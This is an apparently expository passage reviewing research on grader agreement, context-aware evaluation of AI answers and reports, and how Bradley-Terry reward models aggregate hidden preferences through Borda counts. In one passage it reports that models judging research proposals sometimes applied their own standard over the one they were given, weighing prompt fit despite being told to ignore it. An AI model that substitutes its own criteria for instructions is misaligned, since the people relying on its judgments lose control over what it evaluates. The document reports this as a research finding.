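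The two experiments also used different questions, and the mathematician took part only in the second, supplying 15 of its 75 comparisons. A system called Falcon replaced Elicit in the second experiment because Hwang and colleagues couldn't get access to Elicit. The judge and the experts had disagreed most about Elicit, so removing it should have raised agreement and may have hidden part of a real drop. Only one expert graded each question, so neither experiment can show whether experts agree more with each other when they know what a question is for.

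A check on relevance gives firmer evidence. Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with any reasoning the judge had given. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both experiments, they kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often when they had merely picked the question, and called the difference subjective more often when the question was their own. This contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the test treated passages from the same report as independent. Deeper knowledge could explain the contrast, but so could people being easier to talk out of a verdict when they don't know what the question was for.

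### Why agreement figures aren't comparable across benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues compare their results with those of five other evaluations that used pairwise preferences. Two of them, DeepResearch Bench and the test by Fan and colleagues, were mentioned earlier. The other three are OpenScholar and ResearchQA, which cover scholarly questions, and DeepResearchGym, which uses queries from real users.

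| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | not given | 61.1% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The treatment of ties alone moved the experts' figure from 55.0% to 82.9%, so these figures don't establish that ResearchQA had the most reliable graders among those with percentages. Kappa is also on a different scale from percentage agreement, though this matters less. If graders use two verdicts equally often, a kappa of 0.87 means they agree 93.5% of the time.

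Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the three best systems from their data, the experts agreed with each other on 57.0% of pairs and with the judge on 44.6%. When they kept only a strong system and a weak one, the same experts, with the same instructions, agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and with the judge on 83.7%. A wide gap in quality outweighs differences in graders' taste and in the context they imagine, so a benchmark's developers can raise its agreement by including a weak system.

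With the strong and weak systems, the judge agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, and the same is true of DeepResearch Bench. The model of a grade predicts this result for a judge that is merely consistent, so it doesn't necessarily mean the judge grades better than humans. If a grade has four equal parts, a judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored everything else, including what the requester needed, would agree with graders 67% of the time, while graders would agree with one another 58% of the time.

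### Sorting the causes

Agreement figures can't show why people disagree, so some researchers have read through the disagreements and sorted them. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for chat assistants, whose answers are much shorter than research reports. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

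The table gives the share of these disagreements that involved each cause. It omits several categories about safety, model capabilities and refusals, which matter less for research reports. The last column is an inference from the model of a grade, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether context would have helped.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Would knowing the requester help? |
|---|---|---|---|
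| The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Yes |
| The answers assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | Sometimes |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Sometimes |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Rarely |
| Errors in an answer that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% | Rarely |

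A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The two causes that context would clearly address were present in 20% to 30% of MultiPref disagreements and 22% to 32% of HelpSteer2 disagreements, depending on how much the two overlap. Length is the most common cause and the hardest to classify. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. An annotator who preferred the short answer might simply like short answers, or might have imagined that the person was asking from a shop.

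Zhang and colleagues count length as a matter of individual taste and conclude that most disagreements reflect real differences in preference. Developers usually treat these disagreements as random noise (a later section covers how this affects reward models). The way Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause is uncertain. When three of them labelled the same examples independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. They also had to infer the causes from the text, because the annotators hadn't explained their choices.

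### Graders who shared a detailed brief

In newer work, researchers had to explain their disagreements to each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. They were 200–250 words long, so this again isn't evidence about long reports. But the graders had a detailed account of whom they were grading for, which report graders usually lack.

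Baig and colleagues told the graders to imagine they were mentors in Anthropic's research fellowship, choosing projects for the next group of fellows. Each project would have two fellows, four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month per fellow. The researchers also defined each score, from 1 for a typical idea from a language model to 5 for one worthy of a full-time researcher. They told the graders to overlook small flaws that the fellows could fix later, and to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. These instructions gave the graders a purpose, constraints and many of the standards that usually go unstated.

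Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A shared brief doesn't guarantee agreement. It may still have helped, since nobody graded without it for comparison. The conditions also made agreement difficult. One model had written all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering had removed the weakest, so they probably differed little in quality. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal and sometimes worked outside their specialities.

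Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
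| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answers its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and gaps in knowledge add up to 32%, and a longer brief would have fixed few of these. Differing beliefs about how well a technique will work aren't a matter of taste, because an experiment could prove one side wrong, but nobody could settle them on the spot. The fellowship could in principle have told graders how to weigh importance against novelty, so the 21% for that category could be due to missing context. Adding uncertainty about prompts and everything under "other" brings the total to 45%, a generous upper limit on what more context could have resolved.

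To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs is 77%. The discussions didn't raise agreement overall, which was 53% before them and 49% after. Agreement rose only among verdicts that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. Choosing the clearest cases is a sensible way to build a test, but it didn't make any grader more accurate. One researcher supplied the "correct" answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model that scores well may partly have learned that person's taste.

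Models still did poorly. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers, and the others were close to chance. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models judged alone. But the models also sometimes applied their own standard instead of the requester's, even when they had been given it. They were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, yet when both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of their explanations relied on that. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, although on only 18 pairs.

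A low score on this test shows that a model disagrees with certain researchers, and the researchers could be wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring experimental results. A model designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much compute the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the experts did. Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so this doesn't show that the researchers in *TASTE* were wrong, but experimental results can settle who was right. The closest equivalent for a research report is whether it served the person who asked for it, and agreement among graders can't establish that.

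### How to isolate missing context

Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement over long reports comes from missing context. Evidence from shorter texts suggests that it is a substantial minority. Context would clearly have helped with 20% to 32% of the chat disagreements, and with at most 45% of the disagreements that remained among researchers who had a detailed brief. The share could be higher for long reports because their writers make more choices that depend on the reader, or lower because graders have more text to misread.

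An experiment could test this by changing only what graders know. Each requester would write down the context of a real request and choose between two reports. Researchers would then randomly assign graders to three groups. One group would see only the request, another would also see the true context, and the third would see a plausible but false one. If missing context matters, graders in both groups given a context should agree with each other more than graders in the group without one, but only those given the true context should choose more like the requester. Some graders and requesters would repeat their choices a few weeks later to provide an estimate of error. Any stable disagreement left among graders with the true context would mostly be taste. Each group would need the same mix of specialists and non-specialists, so that expertise couldn't explain the result.

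This would be affordable. Detecting a rise in agreement from 58% to 67%, as in the worked example, takes about 490 pairs of reports per group, with two graders for each pair. At the speed and pay of Hwang and colleagues' experts, the grading would take about 520 hours and cost about $16,000 per group, not counting the requesters' pay or any repeated choices.

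## What changes when graders are given the context

Nobody has tested how giving graders this context changes their grades for research reports, but researchers have run parts of that experiment on chat answers. They gave graders the same answers with and without information about the person who asked, and in one case they also tried false information.

### How much requests leave out

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to label 3,580 requests from five datasets that developers use to compare language models. GPT-4o could give a request more than one label. It labelled 76% as open-ended (many different detailed answers would do), 19% as subjective, 18% as missing essential information and 2% as ambiguous. The heat-pump request would count as open-ended, since it closely resembles one of the paper's examples, "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?"

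Some open-ended requests need no further context, so 76% is probably too high an estimate of how many are underspecified. Malaviya and colleagues also asked three models whether a useful answer would require knowing more about the user or the purpose. All three answered yes for 1,881 requests, or 53%. That is a better estimate, although it still relies on models' answers rather than the requesters' own.

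For research reports, the closest evidence comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Three junior researchers used a deep research system for two weeks, and Wen and colleagues picked out the conversations in which a researcher reworded a request after reading the answer. In 176 of 203 cases (87%), the final request contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first requests, 45% left out the scope (such as the period or population), 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. The 87% rate doesn't apply to all requests, because a researcher who was happy with the first report had no reason to reword anything.

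### Giving graders an invented requester

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, as if the assistant had asked the user for details. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is yes. Language models wrote about nine questions per request, each with several possible answers, and GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers. The 251 people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. Because the requester is invented, the experiment can show whether context changes graders' verdicts, but not whether it brings them closer to those of the person who asked.

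Graders compared answers from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models that wrote the answers nor the graders had the context. In the second, the answers stayed the same and only the graders got the context. In the third, the models also got the context and wrote new answers. For each pair of models in each setting, three people compared the answers to each of 100 requests, giving 2,700 human verdicts in total. Five LLM judges, none of which had written the answers, graded the answers to all 1,881 requests.

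Context raised agreement among the LLM judges in every comparison, and all the gains were statistically significant. When the answers stayed the same, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, from 64–73% to 75–81%. Among people it rose by only 3 to 5 points, from 66–71% to 71–75%, and none of these gains was significant. The only significant human gain was 8.7 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B, when the models also had the context while writing their answers.

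These percentages overstate agreement because Malaviya and colleagues measured how often a verdict matched the majority verdict on the same pair. Three graders choosing between two answers at random would score 75%, or 63% if they also declared ties as often as they chose either answer. People's agreement may therefore have been only slightly better than chance, with or without context. The equivalent figures for five graders are 69% and 56%, so the LLM judges moved clearly above chance.

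Malaviya and colleagues also report human agreement for only those pairs in which one answer satisfied more of the context than the other. With the answers fixed, agreement was 79% to 82%, which they present as a gain of 9 to 15 points. However, the baseline they subtract, labelled as human, matches the LLM judges' baseline to the second decimal. Measured against the human baseline reported elsewhere in the paper, the gain is 11 to 13 points. Even this figure compares agreement on the clearest pairs with a baseline that also includes the unclear ones.

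Graders who got the context also got different instructions. People had to mark whether each answer satisfied each item in the context before choosing the better answer. LLM judges were prompted to choose the answer that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context". This turns the context into something like a rubric (a later section covers such rubrics), and graders who count the same items will agree more often even if the items don't matter much. A fairer comparison would give the graders without context a general checklist.

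With context, graders were 5 to 7 points less likely to justify a verdict by style, length or other surface features. This finding has the same problem, because LLM judges with context were prompted to mention in their justifications how well the answers had used it.

### Did context change which model won?

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse the ranking of two models. The table separates the effect of giving context to the graders from the effect of giving it to the models. Each cell shows the percentage of requests won by the first model, then the percentage won by the second. The rest are ties.

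| Models compared | Graders | Nobody has the context | Only graders have it | Models and graders have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
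| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the graders were given context, LLM judges reversed the order of all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level. Human judges reversed none. The largest changes, such as GPT-4o going from a 14-point deficit to a 36-point lead among LLM judges, appeared only when the models had the context too. That change partly reflects how well GPT-4o adapts to a description of the user, which is a separate question from whether graders without context had misjudged its original answers.

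The human result is too weak to show that people don't need context. Judging from the percentages, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 40 requests to 33 without context, and by 47 to 38 with it. Leads this small could easily be luck, so it isn't clear that people had a real preference that context could have reversed. With fewer than 100 usable requests per setting, the study could also have missed a moderate shift. People did declare more ties in two of the three pairs once they had the context, while LLM judges almost stopped declaring them.

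### Whom graders imagine when they aren't told

A model that knows nothing about the user can still write answers that suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 requests for each of several user characteristics, without telling it anything about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different users. It rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts, and more relevant to Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users than to others. The evidence is stronger for some characteristics than for others. On 25 requests per characteristic, Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, and nobody checked its expertise ratings against people's.

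If the same holds for reports, the default response to the heat-pump request would look more like the journalist's explainer than the engineer's tables. Graders who also assume a general reader would reward it, and averaging their scores wouldn't cancel the error.

Two studies of safety suggest that LLM judges without context also assume a fairly typical user. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), three leading models answered questions about health and personal finance. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users whose vulnerability varied with factors such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. An LLM judge scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable users, so the generic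 score was about right or slightly too strict for them, but they scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) repeated the comparison with real people. Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, and a model compiled what each had revealed about their health before a given conversation. An LLM judge then scored 5,657 health conversations with and without this background. Adding the background raised the share rated high-risk by 13 to 17 points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the background became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones moved the other way. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 points. An exercise plan that is fine for most people can be dangerous after surgery,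 and a judge who sees only the plan wouldn't know about the surgery.

Neither study checked the judge's context-aware scores against ratings from clinicians or financial advisers. More importantly, neither tested what happens when the judge gets another user's profile. A list of illnesses might make a judge more cautious about any advice, even advice unrelated to them. In that case, part of the drop in safety scores would come from seeing a worrying profile rather than from a mismatch between the advice and the user.

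### True profiles and scrambled ones

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, ran this kind of test on chat answers. They took 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and paired each with a profile of the user. The profile covers how often the user gives feedback and whether it tends to be critical, as well as age, the price of their phone, how much they use AI, life stage, region and education. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile. A judge that Hong and colleagues had trained on users' choices then compared each assistant's two answers. (They also built a simulated user, which a later section covers.)

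The judge preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile, and in 54.8% when it was given the true profile. The answers were the same in both cases, so the 7.7-point drop came from giving the judge the profile.

A profile could cause such a shift by helping the judge recognise what this user would like, or by encouraging the judge to reward any answer that seems written for a particular person. To separate the two effects, Hong and colleagues gave the judge a scrambled profile, which still reads as a description of a user but no longer matches the person who asked. This removed 57% of the shift, so about 4.4 of the 7.7 points depended on having the right profile, and about 3.3 points appeared even with a wrong one.

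Hong and colleagues don't explain how they scrambled the profiles, which makes the 57% harder to interpret. Mixing details from different users could produce a profile of an unlikely person, such as a retired teenager, which the judge might partly ignore. Swapping in another user's complete profile would give the judge believable but wrong information, which could actively mislead it.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show how large that harm can be. Their model sorted news articles into categories with the help of articles from the user's history. It was 10.1 points more accurate with the user's own history than with a random user's, but only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained to work without any history. Most of the 10.1 points therefore came from the harm done by the wrong history. Much of that harm came from a change of topic, since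 the gap shrank to 0.9 points when the replacement history covered similar articles in the same categories. Sorting news is very different from judging answers, but any false-context control, including the one proposed for reports, should likewise use false context that is as relevant to the request as the true context.

In a closer parallel, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives an LLM judge examples of one person's past verdicts and asks it to predict that person's next one. The control uses the same number and type of examples from other people. With only one example, the person's own verdicts had almost no advantage over other people's, but the advantage grew with more examples. For verdicts on helpfulness, the person's own examples worked better for 20 of 21 evaluators. A judge can therefore learn something specific to one person, but it seems to need more than one example.

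Even with the true profile, the judge in *UXBench Pro* preferred the unpersonalised answer slightly more often than not. It preferred the personalised answer in about 62% of comparisons for users who often give feedback or tend to be critical, but in under 40% for the two-thirds of users who rarely or never give feedback. Some of the personalised answers may also have been worse for any user. All but one of the assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most did worst. The users never judged these pairs, so we don't know whether 54.8% or 62.5% is closer to what they would have said.

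### Profiles help with style more than with needs

To test whether a profile makes judges more accurate, Hong and colleagues used 800 other pairs of answers for which they had evidence of the user's preference. In some cases the user had chosen between two answers. In others the user had asked for a new answer, which the researchers assumed was better. They divided the pairs equally by what made the preferred answer better. The table shows how often judges picked the preferred answer. The figures for prompted judges are averages over 18 general-purpose models. The human judges never saw the profiles.

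| What the preferred answer did better | Prompted judges, without → with profile | Trained judge, without → with profile | People, without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the user's current state | 69% → 69% | 87% → 87% | 87% |
| Inferred an underlying need | 63% → 61% | 81% → 81% | 80% |
| Matched the user's preferred style | 54% → 64% | 62% → 76% | 81% |
| Respected a long-term preference | 59% → 60% | 79% → 85% | 83% |

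On style, the 18 prompted judges were barely better than chance without a profile. All of them improved when given one, as did the trained judge. On underlying needs, the profile made no difference to the trained judge and made the prompted judges slightly worse on average. One likely reason is that these profiles describe the person asking but not why they asked. Knowing that someone is well educated and uses AI heavily may help a judge choose between a technical answer and a simple one, but the judge still doesn't know what the person plans to do with the answer.

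People who saw only the conversation were right about style 81% of the time, more often than the trained judge with a profile. Attentive people can apparently pick up from a conversation much of what a model needs a profile to notice. However, Hong and colleagues used only pairs that had passed a human review, which may have removed some of the cases people find hardest.

Further tests suggest that the profile's content affects the trained judge's grading. An empty profile changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing every detail changed it by 7.3 points overall and 17.4 points on style. The user's expertise had a large effect and their region almost none. But a stricter test of whether the judge used technical proficiency in the right direction didn't produce a significant result, so a judge can be sensitive to a detail without interpreting it correctly.

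Letting judges reason for longer didn't make up for the missing information. Of the four models that Hong and colleagues tested without a profile, only one became more accurate with more reasoning, and GPT-5.5 became 5 points less accurate.

The form of the context matters too. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one met a particular user's criteria. Giving standard reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate, because their training hadn't prepared them for such input. Without any information about the user, the best judge still reached 76% on its strongest topic, because some personal criteria, such as wanting practical detail, are widely shared. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) prevents judges from scoring well this way. It provides over 20,000 examples in which every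 context has a counterpart that reverses the preferred answer, so a judge that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that LLM judges given a short description of a person often disagreed with that person's own choices, largely because the description left out too much. People judging on someone else's behalf were about as accurate as the LLM judges. But when the LLM judges said they were very certain, they were right about 80% of the time.

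### What this means for long reports

None of these experiments gave graders the same long report with and without the requester's context. The closest studies of reports, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, instead changed what the writer knew.

Wen and colleagues removed details from the requests in three benchmarks, had three research agents answer both the full and shortened versions, and scored all the answers against the full request. Removing the scope or replacing technical terms with vague ones clearly lowered scores for most agents and benchmarks, while removing preferences usually made less difference. The citations supported the claims about equally well with either version of the request. A grader who mainly checks citations therefore wouldn't notice that a report had missed what the requester wanted.

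Researchers could use the reports from that study to test directly how missing context affects grading. A judge would score each report written from a shortened request once against that request and once against the full one. The difference between the scores would show how much a grader overlooks by not knowing what the requester left out. Having people grade the reports too would show whether they react less to the added context than LLM judges do, as they seemed to in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

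The chat results suggest giving graders of reports context about the request more than about the requester's personality. A profile like those in *UXBench Pro* might describe the heat-pump engineer as a well-educated, working-age city dweller who uses AI heavily. That could steer a grader towards the tables, but it wouldn't mention the subsidy, the −25 °C nights or her rule about field measurements. A grader would need those facts to judge whether the report's evidence and recommendation were useful to her.

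Giving graders context could also lead them to reward a report for merely repeating the requester's background. When Liu and colleagues compared recommendations, they counted only the report's own advice and excluded passages that restated facts about the user. Chat judges told to check whether an answer "incorporates" the context have no such rule, and a long report can include many sentences like "for a housing agency in a cold region, this is especially important". Researchers could test for this error by adding such sentences to a finished report, without changing its evidence or advice, and checking whether its score rises.

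## What a reward model learns when context is hidden

Graders who imagine different requesters give conflicting verdicts, and a reward model trained on those verdicts has to combine them into a single score for each report. Mathematicians have worked out from the standard fitting method how the model does this.

### From choices to scores

The standard method assumes that each report $y$ written for a request $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the gap between two scores determines how often graders choose one report over the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

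$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Two reports with equal scores each win half the time. A report that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the win rates.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. It scores both reports in a pair, and the formula turns the gap into a predicted probability. Training then adjusts the model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

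$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen report over rejected report} \mid x)$$

If graders choose the heat-pump tables over the explainer in 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward model scores the tables higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

The formula treats a 70–30 split as a modest difference in quality seen by noisy graders. The same split would appear if 70 graders imagined the engineer as the requester, 30 imagined the journalist, and nobody made a mistake. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Bradley-Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. It therefore can't distinguish a pair of reports that firmly divides graders from a pair that nobody can tell apart.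 If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the training data no longer records the disagreement at all.

### Why the score counts wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects a grader's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes who the grader is, which instructions they followed and any lapses of attention. If a reward model for research reports gets only the request and the report, hidden context also includes everything that graders know or imagine about the requester.

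Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores put the reports in order of their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another report from the same pool:

$$\text{BC}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ over } y')$$

Each probability here is an average over the hidden contexts. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. With four candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. A candidate gets one point for each rival the voter ranks lower, so counting points is the same as counting wins.

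*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank reports in order of their win rates. Training raises a report's score if the report wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the report wins less often. Training settles when every report's predicted wins match its actual wins. Since all the reports face the same pool of opponents, a report with a higher win rate must then have a higher score. The paper traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

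The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and a reward model that can give each report any score. Real reward models have limited data and use the same parameters for every report, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which every grader prefers one answer to another, but a simple reward model scores the preferred answer lower. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers end up using Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

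### Four reports and two kinds of requester

Suppose the pool for the heat-pump request contains four reports. A is an expert memo, B is a primer, C is a broad survey and D is a weaker survey. Of the people who send this request, 55% are like the engineer and rank the reports A, C, D, B. The other 45% are like the journalist and rank them B, C, D, A. All of them grade honestly, but the reward model's input doesn't include which group a grader belongs to.

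A gets 3 points from 55% of requesters and none from the rest, for an average of 1.65. B averages 1.35, C 2.00 and D 1.00. C has the highest average, though it is nobody's first choice. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these preferences gives C a score of 0.53, A 0.16, B −0.16 and D −0.53. The fitted model predicts that 59% of requesters prefer C to A, but only 45% do. With one score per report, the model can't match the preferences for every pair, and it overrates C because everybody prefers C to D.

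Without D, A gets 1.10 points, C gets 1.00 and B gets 0.90, so A wins. No requester changed their mind about A, B or C. Voting theorists say that Borda count violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, lists this violation among the reasons not to fit one reward to people with different values.

Instead of a survey, the fourth report could be a weaker version of one of the others, which everyone ranks just below the original. The table shows what happens in each case.

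| Fourth report in the pool | A (memo) | B (primer) | C (survey) | Fourth report | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | – | A |
| Weaker memo | 2.10 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.10 | A |
| Weaker primer | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.55 | 0.90 | B |
| Weaker survey | 1.65 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1.00 | C |

Any of the three originals can win, depending on which one has an inferior copy. This matters in practice because developers usually draw the candidates from a language model, which tends to produce many variants of a few answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to candidates in crowded groups, but developers have to decide how similar two reports must be to count as near-copies.

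Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives graders an incentive to be dishonest. If the engineers pretended to prefer the weaker survey to the better one, C would fall to 1.45 points and their favourite, A, would win with 1.65.

Processing the votes differently also changes the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks reports by how many others they beat by majority vote. Report A beats each of the other three 55–45, so it would win even with D in the pool.

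If the reward model knew each requester's context, none of this would matter. It would put A first for the engineers and B first for the journalists, with or without D, and everyone would get their first choice. With the context hidden, the top-scoring report is everyone's second choice if D is in the pool. If D isn't, the top report is the first choice of 55% and the last choice of 45%. (The next section covers how a report writer responds to such scores.)

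### When the score matches average benefit

C might still be the best choice if everyone had to get the same report. Suppose each requester's first choice is worth 10 to them and their last choice is worth 0, so A's average benefit is 5.5. If C is worth 9 to everybody, it is the better compromise, but if C is worth only 2, choosing it loses most of A's average benefit. The rankings are identical in both cases, so we can't determine from comparisons alone which report does more good. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits.

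They also proved that Borda count and average benefit agree when the differences between a report's value in a particular context and its average value meet three conditions. The differences must be independent from one report to the next, follow the same distribution for every report, and be spread in an ordinary way, such as a bell curve. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions. Requester context usually won't, because the same fact about a requester makes the memo more useful and the primer less useful while barely affecting the survey.

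The two orders also agree if each step down the ranking reduces every requester's benefit by the same amount, because the points then measure benefit directly. Otherwise, Borda count replaces a report's benefit to a requester with its rank among the alternatives, so a report that rescues someone's project counts no more than one they slightly prefer.

Borda count can rank reports differently from average benefit even when a majority prefers the better report in every pair. In one of the paper's examples, the first option gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest 0. The second gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. Their average benefits are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the option with the higher average. Borda count still puts the second option first, because 90% of people prefer it to the third, while only 60% prefer the first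 to the third.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much benefit this can lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, benefits range from 0 to 1, and people choose more reliably between two options when the difference in benefit is larger. If people choose a perfect report over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, the paper's formulas imply that the best option could have up to 6.4 times the average benefit of the Borda winner. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor below about 2.5 when there are many options. These are worst cases rather than estimates of typical losses. They also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits the same formula to users' votes to rank whole models.

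### Requesters who differ and graders who guess

In the four-report example, the requesters graded the reports themselves, so the 55–45 split was real. Hired graders who see only the request have to guess who sent it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis and colleagues describe graders as first inferring an intent from the prompt, then choosing the answer that suits it. The reward model therefore learns from the mix of requesters that graders imagine, which may differ from the real mix.

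If 55% of graders happened to imagine an engineer and 45% a journalist, their comparisons would match the requesters' own, and the reward model would learn the same scores. Graders would still picture the wrong kind of requester about half the time, but these mistakes would cancel out.

Graders introduce bias when they make the same guess about the requester. Suppose 80% of them imagine a newcomer like the journalist. B, the primer, now gets 2.40 points, C gets 2.00, D gets 1.00 and A gets 0.60. The reward model ranks the primer first, although 55% of the real requesters rank it last. The primer wins whenever more than two-thirds of graders imagine the newcomer.

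A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether most requesters are newcomers or most graders assume they are. To find out, the developer needs other evidence, such as the requesters' own verdicts.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context without recording it, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. In the other, it outputs probabilities for ten score levels. The version with a mean and spread predicts choices by imagining one score drawn from each answer's range and asking how often the first is higher:

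$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

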